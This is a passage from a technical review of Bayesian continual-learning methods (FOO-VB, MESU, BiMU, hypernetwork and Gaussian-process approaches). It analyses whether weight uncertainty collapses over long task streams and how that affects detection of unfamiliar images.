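The table compares this run with the 1,000-pass run of Bonnet and colleagues, assuming theirs used 50 hidden units, like their permuted-digit networks. The last column describes a test on ten permuted tasks, reported in the same paper as the 5,000-pass run.

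| | 1,000 passes | 5,000 passes | Ten permuted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 50 | 400 and 400 | 100 and 100 |
| Weights, without biases | 39,700 | 477,600 | 89,400 |
| Initial σ | 0.07 (first layer), 0.28 (second) | 0.05 | 0.047 |
| Images per update | 1 | not given | 128 |
| Images seen | 60 million | 300 million | 12 million |
| Updates | 60 million | 2.3 million, if 128 images each | 93,800 |

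The large difference in the number of updates probably does not explain the disagreement. Zeno and colleagues sum the loss over the images in a batch instead of averaging it, so for a parabolic loss, one batch of 128 images adds as much precision as 128 updates with one image each. The fair way to compare the runs is by the number of images seen, and by that measure the run without a collapse is five times longer.

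The initial spreads do not explain it either. A weight's variance halves once the data have added as much precision as the weight started with. For the first layer, this takes an average curvature of 0.0000033 per image over the whole 1,000-pass run, but only 0.0000013 over the 5,000-pass run. If the curvatures were equal, the variances should therefore have shrunk further in the 5,000-pass run, where no collapse was reported.

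The curvatures were probably very different. If the curvature had stayed constant, σ would have fallen by a factor of about 2.2 between pass 1,000 and pass 5,000, and the histogram would have kept moving. The histogram's convergence implies that the data had almost stopped adding precision. This is plausible for a network with twelve times as many weights, because it can fit the training images with near certainty, which brings the curvature close to zero. It may also need only some of its hidden units, which leaves the weights of the others nearly unconstrained.

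Preprocessing may also contribute. Zeno and colleagues do not describe it for this run, but if they did not normalise the images as Bonnet and colleagues did, the first-layer weights from blank pixels kept their initial σ however long training lasted.

The two results are therefore compatible, since the average σ can collapse in a small network while many weights in a large one keep a high σ. Bonnet and colleagues also find that some weights in wider networks stay highly uncertain when N is large, which supports network size as the explanation. But neither group ran the other's set-up, so this explanation remains an inference.

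Zeno and colleagues did not test unfamiliar images, so the 5,000-pass run also doesn't show whether the surviving variance helps detect them. When they measured the accuracy of FOO-VB Diagonal, they set every weight to its mean, so σ had no direct effect on the predictions.

### Ten tasks and two hundred

The share of weights with a low σ grew with each of Zeno and colleagues' ten permuted tasks, as it did in the 2018 paper. After the last task, FOO-VB Diagonal averaged about 88% accuracy over all ten. Online EWC and plain gradient descent reached 85% and 77% with the best settings the researchers found.

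Bonnet and colleagues extended the stream to 200 tasks. They trained a network with 50 hidden units on each image once per task, or 12 million images in total. FOO-VB Diagonal's accuracy on each new task, measured just after training on it, fell to about 70%.

The ten-task test also used 12 million images, because each task lasted 20 passes. FOO-VB therefore accumulated evidence from the same number of images in both experiments, but the second had 20 times as many different tasks and a network with fewer than half as many weights. The inability to learn thus seems to depend on how many different tasks a network of a given size has to learn, and not just on how many updates have narrowed its posterior.

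After all 200 tasks, MESU's average accuracy on the last five was 91.3%, compared with 88.5% for Online EWC and 87.0% for SI. This measure somewhat favours MESU, whose window was also five tasks long. Unlike MESU, however, Online EWC and SI had to be given the task boundaries. Plain gradient descent and EWC Stream forgot most of what they had learned.

Over all 200 tasks, FOO-VB had a higher average accuracy than MESU. MESU's accuracy on the five most recent tasks stayed around 90% throughout the stream, but this required forgetting older tasks. The better method therefore depends on whether old tasks are likely to return.

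The version of FOO-VB that keeps some correlations lost only about 2% in average accuracy over ten tasks, but it required too much computation to include in the 200-task comparison. Zeno and colleagues measured about 0.68 seconds for one update of a somewhat larger network with ten draws. At that speed, 12 million updates would take about 94 days.

### Detection after two hundred tasks

In the test against Fashion-MNIST at the end of the stream, MESU did well and FOO-VB Diagonal came last, behind the networks without weight variances. The article shows these scores only in a plot.

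Misclassified images alone cannot lower the ROC AUC below the network's accuracy on the familiar images. Suppose a network misclassifies 30% of the familiar images and assigns each of them a higher uncertainty than every clothing picture. If it assigns the other 70% a lower uncertainty than every clothing picture, the ROC AUC is 0.70. For a lower score, the network must also fail to separate clothing from some digits that it classifies correctly. This bound helps to separate the effect of collapsed variances from that of failing to learn the last task.

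MESU may detect clothing better than FOO-VB partly because its weights gained variance that FOO-VB's never had. Both methods start with the same standard deviations, about 0.07 in the first layer. MESU's prior on this stream has a standard deviation of 1, so its forgetting term pulls each first-layer variance toward a value almost 200 times the initial one. Any first-layer weight with a curvature below about 0.00065 per image ends up with a larger variance than it started with. FOO-VB has no such term and can increase a weight's variance only where the curvature is negative.

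The 1,000-pass experiment avoids this problem because MESU's prior there has a σ of 0.06, slightly below the first layer's initial spread, so the pull toward the prior cannot widen the weights beyond their starting point. This makes it the cleaner test of whether preventing a collapse preserves detection.

Bonnet and colleagues also varied the window and the width of the network, using 50, 256, 512 and 1,024 hidden units. Narrow networks were most accurate on the last five tasks with a window of about five tasks, while wider ones benefited from windows of 20 tasks or more. With larger windows, the wider networks kept some ability to judge uncertainty even when they had trouble learning new tasks. Rigidity and failed detection can therefore occur separately, at least in part. A network can have enough weights with narrow distributions to slow its learning, but enough with wide distributions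 that its samples still give different predictions.

### A thousand tasks

Cottart and colleagues lengthened the stream to 1,000 permuted tasks, again with one image per update and one pass per task. They used a network with 100 hidden units and repeated the experiment with 2,000. Besides BiMU, they tested three other methods for binary weights:

- BayesBiNN, by Meng and colleagues, applies a Bayesian update to binary weights without explicit forgetting.
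- The straight-through estimator (STE) is not Bayesian. It trains a hidden real number for each weight, and the network uses only its sign.
- Synaptic Metaplasticity makes a weight harder to flip the more training has strengthened it.

The table gives average accuracy on the last five tasks and the ROC AUC against Fashion-MNIST, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy, 100 units | ROC AUC, 100 units | Accuracy, 2,000 units | ROC AUC, 2,000 units |
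|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiMU | 90.3% | 0.99 | 95.2% | 1.00 |
| BayesBiNN | 41.1% | 0.57 | 86.6% | 0.80 |
| STE | 29.4% | 0.69 | 47.4% | 0.61 |
| Synaptic Metaplasticity | 10.3% | not given | 10.3% | 0.00 |
| MESU | 91.7% | 0.95 | 93.0% | 0.86 |
| Plain gradient descent | 66.6% | 0.87 | 90.6% | 0.98 |
| Online EWC | 81.8% | 0.66 | 91.5% | 0.44 |
| SI | 74.4% | 0.66 | 92.8% | 0.96 |

With 100 units, the two methods designed to forget are the most accurate and the best at detection. BayesBiNN's detection is close to guessing. Its ROC AUC was about 0.75 after 100 tasks, so its detection seems to decline as the stream goes on. But its accuracy also fell, from 68% to 41%, and by the bound above, errors on familiar digits could account for the whole loss of detection.

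The results with 2,000 units give less support to the idea that detection requires forgetting. Plain gradient descent reaches 0.98 and SI 0.96, both ahead of MESU at 0.86. On this stream, an ordinary wide network with no posterior was a better detector than a Bayesian one designed to keep its uncertainty. The paper calls MESU strong and says that the other baselines lag behind, but only some of them do.

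MESU's lower score in the wide network may have to do with its settings. Cottart and colleagues chose each method's settings with an automatic search on ten validation tasks. They scored the settings by accuracy on the first task, on the latest task and on average, without considering uncertainty. The search gave MESU a window of about ten tasks in the narrow network and about 27 in the wide one. A longer window narrows the posterior, and the scoring did not penalize this if accuracy was good.

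### Consolidation methods and plain gradient descent

EWC and SI both protect important weights, yet with 100 hidden units they were much worse at detection than plain gradient descent. The scores vary between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 for EWC and 0.17 for SI, but a gap of 0.21 is hard to attribute to chance.

One possible reason is that they had partly stopped learning. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each method's best accuracy and its accuracy on the last task, calculated by inverting the rigidity scores of Cottart and colleagues. It also lists the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights.

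| Hidden units | Method | Learning rate | Gap to best accuracy | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Plain gradient descent | 0.0009 | 2 | 0.87 |
| 100 | Online EWC | 0.003 | 15 | 0.66 |
| 100 | SI | 0.003 | 20 | 0.66 |
| 2,000 | Plain gradient descent | 0.001 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 2,000 | SI | 0.0015 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 2,000 | Online EWC | 0.006 | 1 | 0.44 |

In the narrow network, plain gradient descent forgets old tasks quickly but still learns each new one almost as well as it learned earlier ones. EWC and SI get worse at learning new tasks, so they are less sure of the digits that count as familiar. This must partly explain their low scores. Misclassified digits alone cannot explain them, because EWC still classifies roughly 80% of the last task's digits correctly, while its ROC AUC is well below 0.8.

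A failure to learn can't be the general explanation, because in the wide network EWC learns the last task to within one point of its best and still has a ROC AUC of only 0.44. This is worse than guessing, since a clothing picture gets a lower uncertainty than a familiar digit more often than not. SI, which works on the same principle, does not have this problem.

The learning rate fits the pattern better than the presence of a penalty. At each width, the methods with higher learning rates have lower ROC AUCs. Larger steps on single images can produce larger weights, which make predictions more confident for both clothing and digits. Six results are too few to establish this, and the learning rates were tuned along with the other settings, so no two runs differ only in learning rate. Still, the evidence that consolidation harms detection is weaker than the results with 100 units suggest.

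### How much forgetting contributes to BiMU's score

BiMU differs from BayesBiNN mainly in that it forgets and it limits how far a weight can move in one update. Cottart and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences by varying N on a stream of 100 tasks, using a network with 100 hidden units.

| Method | N | Accuracy, last five tasks | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiMU | 100 | 27.1% | 0.99 |
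| BiMU | 400 | 73.5% | 1.00 |
| BiMU | 700 | 90.3% | 0.99 |
| BiMU | 1,000 | 89.1% | 0.98 |
| BiMU | 1,900 | 86.6% | 0.96 |
| BiMU | 100,000 | 83.7% | 0.94 |
| BayesBiNN | none | 67.9% | 0.75 |

At N = 100,000, BiMU hardly forgets. If the other settings match those of the 1,000-task experiment, an undecided weight would take about 190 tasks to lose 63% of its evidence, almost twice the length of this stream. Weights already close to −1 or +1 would take far longer. The ROC AUC is still 0.94. Using the best window instead raises it by about 0.05, while BayesBiNN scores 0.19 lower than BiMU at N = 100,000.

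Most of BiMU's advantage over BayesBiNN on this stream therefore seems to come from the step size and other differences between the two methods. BayesBiNN's scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 between runs, so the gap of 0.19 is only about two standard errors. Forgetting may also matter more over 1,000 tasks than over 100. The paper does not report results for BiMU with a very large N on the longer stream.

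In the same experiment, Cottart and colleagues plotted histograms of the weights' probabilities of being +1. The probabilities were spread broadly when N was small and piled up near 0 and 1 when N was 100,000, as they did for BayesBiNN. By this measure, the posteriors for N = 100,000 and BayesBiNN had both saturated, yet one detected clothing with a ROC AUC of 0.94 and the other with 0.75, so a saturated histogram is a poor guide to detection. The few weights that remain uncertain may be enough for good detection, and the histogram also doesn't show how extreme the other probabilities are.

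The activation function, which turns a hidden unit's total input into its output, had a larger effect than N. Binary networks usually output the sign of the total input. In the main experiments, BiMU and BayesBiNN instead used a new function, the Reverse Binary Gate, which outputs 1 when the total input is far from zero in either direction and 0 otherwise. On the 100-task stream, using the sign instead lowered BiMU's ROC AUC from 0.99 to 0.76 and its accuracy from 90.3% to 81.8%. BayesBiNN's ROC AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.54.

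BiMU beats BayesBiNN by a similar margin with either activation function, so its update rule does help. But its lead over MESU depends on the function. On the same stream, MESU scored 0.91 with ordinary ReLU units, well above BiMU with the sign function. The new function lowered MESU's score to 0.80.

### Repetition compared with length

The 1,000-pass and 1,000-task experiments each involve 60 million single-image updates. A network trained with plain gradient descent lost its ability to detect unfamiliar images in the first but kept most or all of it in the second. The number of updates alone therefore does not make an ordinary network overconfident.

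Repetition is the more likely cause, because a network that already classifies nearly all its images correctly can lower the loss only by making its predictions more extreme. When the tasks keep changing, each new task makes the network misclassify many images. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply, so training makes the outputs less extreme, and one pass per task is too short for the overconfidence to build up again. The two experiments also differ in network width and learning rate, so they do not prove that repetition is the cause, but the difference in outcome is large.

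Changing the task gives less protection to Bayesian networks without forgetting. FOO-VB Diagonal lost detection on the repeated images and did worst on the 200 tasks. This fits the theory that precision accumulates in both cases, although the results on the 200 tasks reflect a failure to learn as well as the collapse.

### The weaknesses of the clothing test

Fashion-MNIST images are easy to detect as unfamiliar because they are brighter than MNIST digits. Their average pixel value is about 0.29, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, compared with 0.13 for MNIST. If both sets go through the normalisation used for the digits, the sum of squared pixel values is about 1.6 times as large for the clothing images. In a network whose first-layer variances have evened out, this difference alone gives the hidden units 1.6 times the variance. A detector could therefore do fairly well by responding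 only to brightness, regardless of which patterns the network has learned.

A stricter test would use digits under a permutation the network has never seen, since brightness would not distinguish them from the training images. It would also be closer to detecting a change of task, which a continual learner needs to do. Bonnet and colleagues and Cottart and colleagues both report results with Fashion-MNIST as the unfamiliar images for their permuted streams, so a ROC AUC of 0.99 on that test does not mean that the network would recognise a new permutation as unfamiliar.

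Some of MESU's advantage over ordinary networks could also come from the choice of measure, because Bonnet and colleagues score the two kinds of network by different types of uncertainty. Reporting the aleatoric score for MESU too would have shown how much of the advantage comes from that choice. Cottart and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the score they used with each method, but the appendix does not give this information.

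The two papers with detection results on digits come from the same research group and share several authors, including Bonnet, Cottart and Querlioz, so their agreement that forgetting helps is not independent confirmation. Zeno and colleagues are a separate group, but they measured only spreads and accuracy. All three papers link to public code. Another group could use it to run FOO-VB Diagonal and MESU at several widths on the same stream, with unseen permutations as the unfamiliar images and the same uncertainty score for every method.

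## Experiments on streams of natural images

The photograph experiments of Bonnet and colleagues and of Cottart and colleagues show no clear case of vanishing uncertainty. But they are unlikely to reveal one, because they measure detection only on short streams and train only the last layers of the network.

### Four sets of animals, and whales

In *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, a classifier sorts photographs into five animal families, such as felines, with four species in each. Each of the four tasks introduces one new species from every family, so the five possible answers stay the same while the animals change. Bonnet and colleagues ran this stream 50 times with random assignments of species to tasks, and compared MESU with plain gradient descent.

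Both classifiers have 64 hidden units. Their input is 512 features that ResNet18, an image network pretrained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, computes from each picture. ResNet18's weights stay fixed. After three tasks, MESU still had an accuracy of 93% on the first task, against 72% for gradient descent. On the fourth task, which neither classifier had seen, MESU reached 74% and gradient descent 65%.

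Whales, which belong to none of the five families, served as the unfamiliar class. MESU's epistemic uncertainty separated them from the familiar animals, but the ordinary network's aleatoric uncertainty did not. The article shows this with plots of the score distributions rather than a ROC AUC.

As in the digit experiments, this comparison uses epistemic uncertainty for one network and aleatoric uncertainty for the other, so part of the difference may come from the choice of score. The ordinary network had also forgotten more. If the familiar test images include species from earlier tasks, it would have been unsure about many of them, making whales harder to pick out. And the comparison includes no Bayesian network without forgetting, such as FOO-VB Diagonal, so it can't show whether MESU's forgetting contributed to the result.

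Whales were not entirely new to the system either. ImageNet's classes include the killer whale and the grey whale, so ResNet18 had already learned features that distinguish them from other animals, and only the small classifier on top had not been trained on whales.

### Household objects filmed by robots

She, Feng and colleagues (2019) built *OpenLORIS-Object*, a dataset for robots that must keep recognising objects as conditions change. Robots with depth cameras filmed everyday objects in homes, offices and shopping malls. The researchers varied the lighting, how much of the object is hidden, its size in pixels, and the clutter around it, each at three levels of difficulty. (Cottart and colleagues list the third factor as "pixel corruption".) Each combination of factor and level is one task, which gives twelve tasks, all with the same classes of object.

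Cottart and colleagues used VGG19, another network trained on ImageNet, to turn each of these images into 25,088 features, and kept its weights fixed. A single linear layer learned to classify the objects from these features in one pass through the stream. To imitate devices with little memory, the researchers also trained the layer on random subsets of 8,192 and 1,024 features. They left the class "toy" out of training and used its images as the unfamiliar data. The table gives the ROC AUC after all twelve tasks, averaged over five runs.

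| Method | Uncertainty | 1,024 features | 8,192 features | 25,088 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiMU | epistemic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| BiMU | aleatoric | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| BayesBiNN | epistemic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| BayesBiNN | aleatoric | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| MESU | epistemic | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| MESU | aleatoric | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Online EWC | aleatoric | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
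| SI | aleatoric | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Plain gradient descent | aleatoric | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| STE | aleatoric | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Synaptic Metaplasticity | aleatoric | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

Plain gradient descent reaches 1.00 at 8,192 features without any weight variances. BayesBiNN, which has no explicit forgetting, matches BiMU's epistemic score at every size, so it shows no sign here of its collapse on long streams of digits. Cottart and colleagues attribute this to the stream being short. Its 442,194 images amount to about seven tasks of Permuted MNIST, while BayesBiNN's poor digit scores came after 100 and 1,000 tasks.

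The tuned settings are another reason why the table provides little evidence about forgetting. With 1,024 or 8,192 features, an undecided weight in BiMU would lose 63% of its old evidence over roughly 60,000 to 70,000 images, or about two tasks. Forgetting was therefore active, but BayesBiNN already scored 1.00, so there was no room for improvement. With 25,088 features there was room, but the same loss would take about 740,000 images, which is longer than the whole stream. MESU's settings were even more extreme, since its variances would need over ten million updates to settle at the two larger sizes.

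The lower scores at 25,088 features can't be due to long training, since the stream is the same length at every size. Ordinary networks lost at least as much as Bayesian ones, so collapsed variances can't explain both drops. Overconfidence is a more likely cause, because the linear layer adds up three times as many terms as at 8,192 features, which tends to widen the gaps between its outputs.

The score of 0.50 for gradient descent at 1,024 features probably has a similar cause. The automatic search gave this network a learning rate of 89.5, compared with 0.01 at 8,192 features. Such a high rate can make the network so confident that nearly all its scores tie. The standard deviation across the five runs was 0.00, as expected if the scores tied.

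MESU's two rows are also relevant to the whale experiment. Switching from aleatoric to epistemic uncertainty raises MESU's ROC AUC by 0.09 at 1,024 features and lowers it by 0.02 at 8,192, so the choice of uncertainty score can matter as much as the training method.

Standardising the features affected accuracy more than detection. When Cottart and colleagues standardised the 8,192 features using averages from the training data, MESU's accuracy rose from 87.0% to 92.6% and gradient descent's from 86.3% to 92.3%, while BiMU reached 91.0%. Every method with a reported ROC AUC scored 0.99 or 1.00, which suggests that toys are too easy to detect for this test to distinguish the methods. The main comparison uses unstandardised features because a device in the field would not know the training averages in advance.

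### What a fixed feature extractor leaves untested

VGG19 has about 20 million weights in its convolutional layers, and the experiment gives none of them a variance. The linear layer has at most about 450,000 weights. The results therefore don't show whether variances would collapse in the convolutional layers, or whether those layers, if they kept learning, would start to map toys onto features of familiar objects.

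A linear layer does have one advantage as a test. The curvature of its loss with respect to the weight from feature xᵢ to class k is

$$p_k(1-p_k)\,x_i^2,$$

which is never negative. The saddle points that can widen a weight's distribution in a deeper network don't occur, so Gaussian variances can only shrink unless the update forgets. Average variances over the course of this stream would have been a clean check of the theory, but Cottart and colleagues report only accuracy and detection.

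Detection can survive this shrinkage because many features from VGG19's last block are zero for any given image. If a feature responds to toys but seldom to the other 18 classes, its weights receive little evidence and keep a wide distribution. The weights from MNIST's blank border pixels are also wide at first, but Permuted MNIST narrows them. OpenLORIS-Object shows the same classes in different light or clutter, so many of its wide distributions should stay wide. Detection might therefore last through a longer stream of this kind even without forgetting, but it might fail if the stream keeps introducing new kinds of object.

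### Training the whole network on CIFAR

Bonnet and colleagues also trained a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers from scratch on small colour photographs. The first task covered the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and ten more tasks each added ten classes from CIFAR-100. Each task had its own output layer. MESU had the highest average accuracy over the 11 tasks and beat both EWC and SI on all but three of them.

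They then cut each task into up to 16 pieces and cycled through the tasks one piece at a time. EWC and SI deteriorated sharply because they measure the importance of weights at task boundaries, which no longer meant much. With 16 pieces, MESU was 2 to 17 percentage points more accurate than Adam, a standard optimiser without protection against forgetting.

The article's main text reports only accuracy for this experiment, with no test on unfamiliar images. This is unfortunate, because the set-up suits such a test well. Each image appears 60 times, the kind of repetition that made uncertainty vanish on MNIST, and all the convolutional layers have variances. The researchers also ran MESU with a window ten times longer than the best one, and describe that run as practically equivalent to FOO-VB Diagonal. Comparing the two MESU runs on an unfamiliar class would have tested how forgetting affects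 detection in a network that learns its own features.

### Asking for a label only when the samples disagree

A network whose uncertainty estimates remain useful can need fewer labels and weight updates. Cottart and colleagues used BiMU to classify each incoming image with ten sampled networks. The system received a label and updated its weights only if the variation ratio, the share of predictions that differed from the most common one, reached a fixed threshold.

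They tested this on OpenLORIS-Object with 8,192 features and all 19 classes. To make the stream uneven, they removed 50% to 80% of the training images from every class with fewer than 700. The test set had the same number of images from each class.

| Rule for requesting a label | Share of images labelled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every image | 100% | 87.76% |
| Ratio of at least 0.1 | 3.97% | 90.91% |
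| Ratio of at least 0.3 | 3.10% | 88.70% |
| Ratio of at least 0.5 | 1.37% | 79.27% |
| Ratio of at least 0.8 | 0% | 5.26% |

The result at 3.10% is best read as a tie with full training, because its standard deviation over five runs is 1.94 points, about twice the gain. The gain at 3.97% is clearer. At a threshold of 0.8, the untrained network's disagreement was never high enough to trigger a first label request, so its accuracy stayed at chance.

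Class imbalance explains part of the gain over full training. When a network updates on every image, the common classes supply most of the updates, although the test gives rare classes equal weight. Sampled networks soon make the same predictions for common objects, so the rule skips most of them and uses a larger share of its updates on rare ones. Cottart and colleagues found that accuracy on rare classes accounted for most of the improvement at small label budgets. They saw the same in a separate stream of animal photographs, which had 1,997 butterflies but only 62 pandas. With labels for 11% of the images, accuracy on rare animals was 41 points higher with the rule than with random requests. A network that trained on every image but gave rare classes more weight in the loss would have been a stronger baseline.

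Another part of the gain may come from longer memory, because BiMU forgets only when it updates. With this experiment's settings, old evidence in an undecided weight fades over about 48,000 updates. Full training makes several times that many updates, while training on 3.1% of the stream makes fewer than 14,000, so the early tasks fade much less.

Neither explanation makes the disagreement signal irrelevant. Cottart and colleagues also tried a threshold that moves to keep requests near a budget B:

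$$\tau = B+\mathrm{sign}(\epsilon)\,|\epsilon|^{\gamma},$$

where ε is the share of images labelled so far minus B. With γ = 0.01, even a tiny overshoot lifts the threshold to around 0.9, which practically no image reaches, and a tiny undershoot drops it to zero, which every image reaches. The system then requests labels at nearly regular intervals, whatever the samples predict. At a budget of 3%, this gave an accuracy of 73.9%, about 15 points less than the fixed threshold achieved with almost the same number of labels.

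Selective training also saves computing time. On a small microcontroller, one update took about 19 times as long as one forward pass. Cottart and colleagues estimate that, with two sampled networks instead of ten, selective training takes an average of 45 milliseconds per image and full training takes 559. The corresponding accuracies are 89.3% and 91.0%, but the figure for full training comes from the balanced stream with standardised features, so only the times are directly comparable.

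BayesBiNN detected toys perfectly at 8,192 features, yet requesting labels by its uncertainty worked worse than requesting them at random. Cottart and colleagues suggest that its uncertainty was high overall but reflected mainly the latest images, so it did not distinguish rare classes from common ones. BayesBiNN's variances had not collapsed, so a remaining spread in the weights is not enough to make label requests useful. Predictions from the sampled weights also have to disagree on the familiar images that the network has yet to learn.

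### Following uncertainty through a stream

The timing of BiMU's label requests gives some idea of how its uncertainty changed. On average, 46% of the requests within a task came in its first quarter and 13% in its last. BiMU was evidently still reacting to new conditions in the twelfth task, where the first quarter's share was 47%. But these are shares of each task's total, so they could have stayed the same even if the number of requests had shrunk from task to task, as one would expect with vanishing uncertainty.

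In *Adaptive Robust Continual Learning based on Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation*, Kandel and Dera say that earlier work had not analysed how uncertainty changes over a sequence of tasks. They motivate this analysis with medical diagnosis and autonomous driving, but their experiments use streams of five handwritten-digit tasks. Their method calculates how the mean and variance of the weights carry through each layer to the prediction, instead of sampling networks.

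The average variance of the predictions fell over five permuted tasks but rose when each task introduced two new digits. Kandel and Dera attribute the rise to declining confidence about the earlier digits, so a rising average can be a symptom of forgetting. They did not measure the variance on unfamiliar images, so neither trend shows whether the model got better or worse at detecting them.

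## Models that keep a posterior per task or over functions

The remedies so far use one distribution over the weights for the whole stream. An older line of work, mostly from 2018 to 2021, instead keeps a separate weight posterior for each task or puts the posterior on the network's outputs. In its two best-known methods, every task starts from a fresh prior, so precision does not build up across tasks.

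### A network that generates posteriors

A single posterior can represent all tasks only if some region of weight space suits them all. *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* (Henning, Cervera and colleagues, 2021) avoids this requirement by giving each task its own posterior. These posteriors come from a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the parameters of another network. It takes a short list of numbers, called a task embedding, and outputs a mean and a variance for every weight of the main network, which classifies the images. Each task has its own embedding.

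To learn task t, the method first saves a copy of the hypernetwork. It then trains the hypernetwork and the new embedding to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_t}[\text{loss on }D_t]+\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,p)+\beta\sum_{s<t}D\left(q_s^{\text{saved}}\,\|\,q_s\right).$$

The first two terms fit the new posterior to the new data, starting from the same prior p for every task. The last term penalises any difference D between the posteriors that the saved and current hypernetworks produce for each old task. This needs no old data. It also makes forgetting easier to prevent, because the hypernetwork has to preserve only one output per task.

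As in VCL, repeated passes over a task's data are harmless, but the posteriors can still be too narrow. Henning and colleagues had to scale down the divergence from the prior to train their larger networks, and they tried factors as small as one millionth. Scaling down the divergence narrows the posterior, as it does in GVCL.

At test time the model has to work out which task an image belongs to. It draws 100 networks from each task's posterior, averages their predictions, and uses the posterior whose average prediction has the lowest entropy.

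### Why the wrong posteriors stay uncertain

Suppose that in the two-input toy network, task A varies only x₁ and task B varies only x₂. A single posterior carried through both tasks ends with σ = 0.1 for both weights, so the output variance is 0.01 for an input from either task. If each task has its own posterior, task A's posterior still has σ = 2 for w₂. For the task B input (0, 1), task A's posterior gives an output variance of 4, while task B's gives 0.01.

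Henning and colleagues explain their results in the same way. When one posterior has trained on every task, the networks drawn from it have similar hidden activations on all the data, so nearly all disagreement has to come from the output layers. When a posterior has trained on only one task, the hidden layers of its networks can differ too. They illustrate this with three small tasks, each separating two clusters of points in a plane. When the task had to be inferred, VCL with a separate output layer per task classified 45% of points correctly, and the hypernetwork with Gaussian posteriors classified 81% correctly. A more flexible posterior that can represent correlations between weights reached 100%, though it lost this advantage on most of the image tests.

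Permuted MNIST suits separate posteriors especially well. Each one keeps some input weights that its task's data don't constrain, whereas a single posterior trained on successive tasks soon has none left. If a tenth of the pixels are blank in every image of one task, about a tenth of the bright pixels in another task's digits fall on those positions, where the weights in the first task's posterior still have their prior spread.

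### Results when the task is unknown

The table gives accuracy after the last task. Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-10 each have five tasks with two classes per task. A prediction counts as wrong if the model picks the wrong task.

| Method | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | 10 permuted tasks | 100 permuted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online EWC, separate output layers | 47.7% | not given | 81.1% | not given |
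| VCL, separate output layers | 58.8% | 16.0% | 85.4% | not given |
| Hypernetwork, one set of weights per task | 70.9% | 54.8% | 94.2% | 70.1% |
| Hypernetwork, one posterior per task | 71.7% | 61.9% | 96.1% | 85.8% |
| The same, told the task | 99.7% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.8% |

Keeping a separate solution for each task works clearly better than carrying one posterior forward, but on Split MNIST the weight variances contribute less than one percentage point. They matter more on CIFAR-10 and on 100 permuted tasks.

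Results with different uncertainty scores also suggest that the variances are not the main source of accuracy on Split MNIST. Choosing the task by entropy or by the standard deviation of the sampled probabilities gave 71.7% accuracy, while choosing it by mutual information gave 46.5%. Mutual information gives the output variance the most weight of the three scores. When that variance is small, mutual information is proportional to it, the standard deviation grows only with its square root, and entropy hardly depends on it.

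Henning and colleagues conclude that the remaining errors come from the uncertainty estimates and not from the hypernetwork, because fully separate posteriors did no better (68.4%). This holds for the fully connected network in the table. In a small convolutional network, however, separate posteriors reached 85.5% and the hypernetwork only 74.1%, so sharing one hypernetwork lowered accuracy there. Judging 100 images from the same task together raised accuracy to over 99% in both networks, but this helps only if images arrive in such groups.

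The ten permuted tasks were easier than usual. The researchers padded each image from 784 to 1,024 pixels before shuffling, which raises the share of positions that are always blank from about 10% to 31% under the assumption above. They note that padding may make the task easier to infer. With unpadded images and a smaller network, accuracy was 89.9%.

Having to infer the task lowers accuracy by less than 0.1 points with ten tasks and by 11 points with 100. This loss grows much faster than the number of wrong posteriors, which rises only elevenfold, so each one was probably also more likely to give confident predictions on another task's digits. These accuracies do not show whether the variances shrank as one hypernetwork stored more posteriors.

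An image that belongs to no task is harder to handle, because it looks familiar if even one posterior gives it low uncertainty. If each posterior has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance of failing to detect the image is about 10% with ten tasks and 63% with 100. Detection could therefore get worse as tasks are added, even if no variance shrinks. The image experiments don't test this, because they measure the choice among known tasks.

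### Uncertainty that grows with distance

*Functional Regularisation for Continual Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Titsias, Schwarz and colleagues, 2019) places the posterior over the network's outputs. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the outputs at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel k(x, x′) is the prior covariance between the outputs at x and x′, so it determines how much an observation at one input narrows the prediction at another.

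After each task, the method stores a small set Z of training images, called inducing inputs, with the mean and covariance S of the posterior over the outputs at those images. While later tasks train, a penalty keeps the shared layers compatible with these stored distributions. The variance of the output at a new input x is

$$\sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_{xZ}\,K_Z^{-1}\,(K_Z-S)\,K_Z^{-1}\,k_{Zx},$$

where K_Z is the matrix of kernel values among the stored inputs, and k_xZ lists those between x and each of them. With a single stored input z, k(z, z) = 1 and a stored variance s, this becomes

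$$\sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-(1-s)\,k(x,z)^2.$$

With z = 0, s = 0.01 and the common radial kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), the variance is 0.01 at x = 0, 0.64 at x = 1 and 0.98 at x = 2, where it is close to the prior variance of 1. More data near zero would lower s but hardly change the variance at x = 2. Later tasks do not change s, because the method stores it and leaves it fixed.

This behaviour depends on the kernel. Titsias and colleagues use a different one, the dot product of two feature vectors, k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′), where φ(x) is the output of the last hidden layer. The output weights have a prior variance of 1 here. This amounts to an ordinary network in which only the output layer is Bayesian, with a full covariance matrix for each task's output weights. If the only feature is x itself and the stored input is z = 1, the formula gives a variance of 0.01x². The prior variance is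 x², so the variance stays at a hundredth of its prior value however far x moves from the data.

With more features, an unfamiliar image can have the prior variance only if it activates features that the stored images do not. If the stored image is a digit with features (1, 0), an image with features (0, 1) has the prior variance of 1. But if the network also maps a shoe to (1, 0), the shoe has the digit's variance of 0.01. Training on digits does not penalize the network for giving both the same features.

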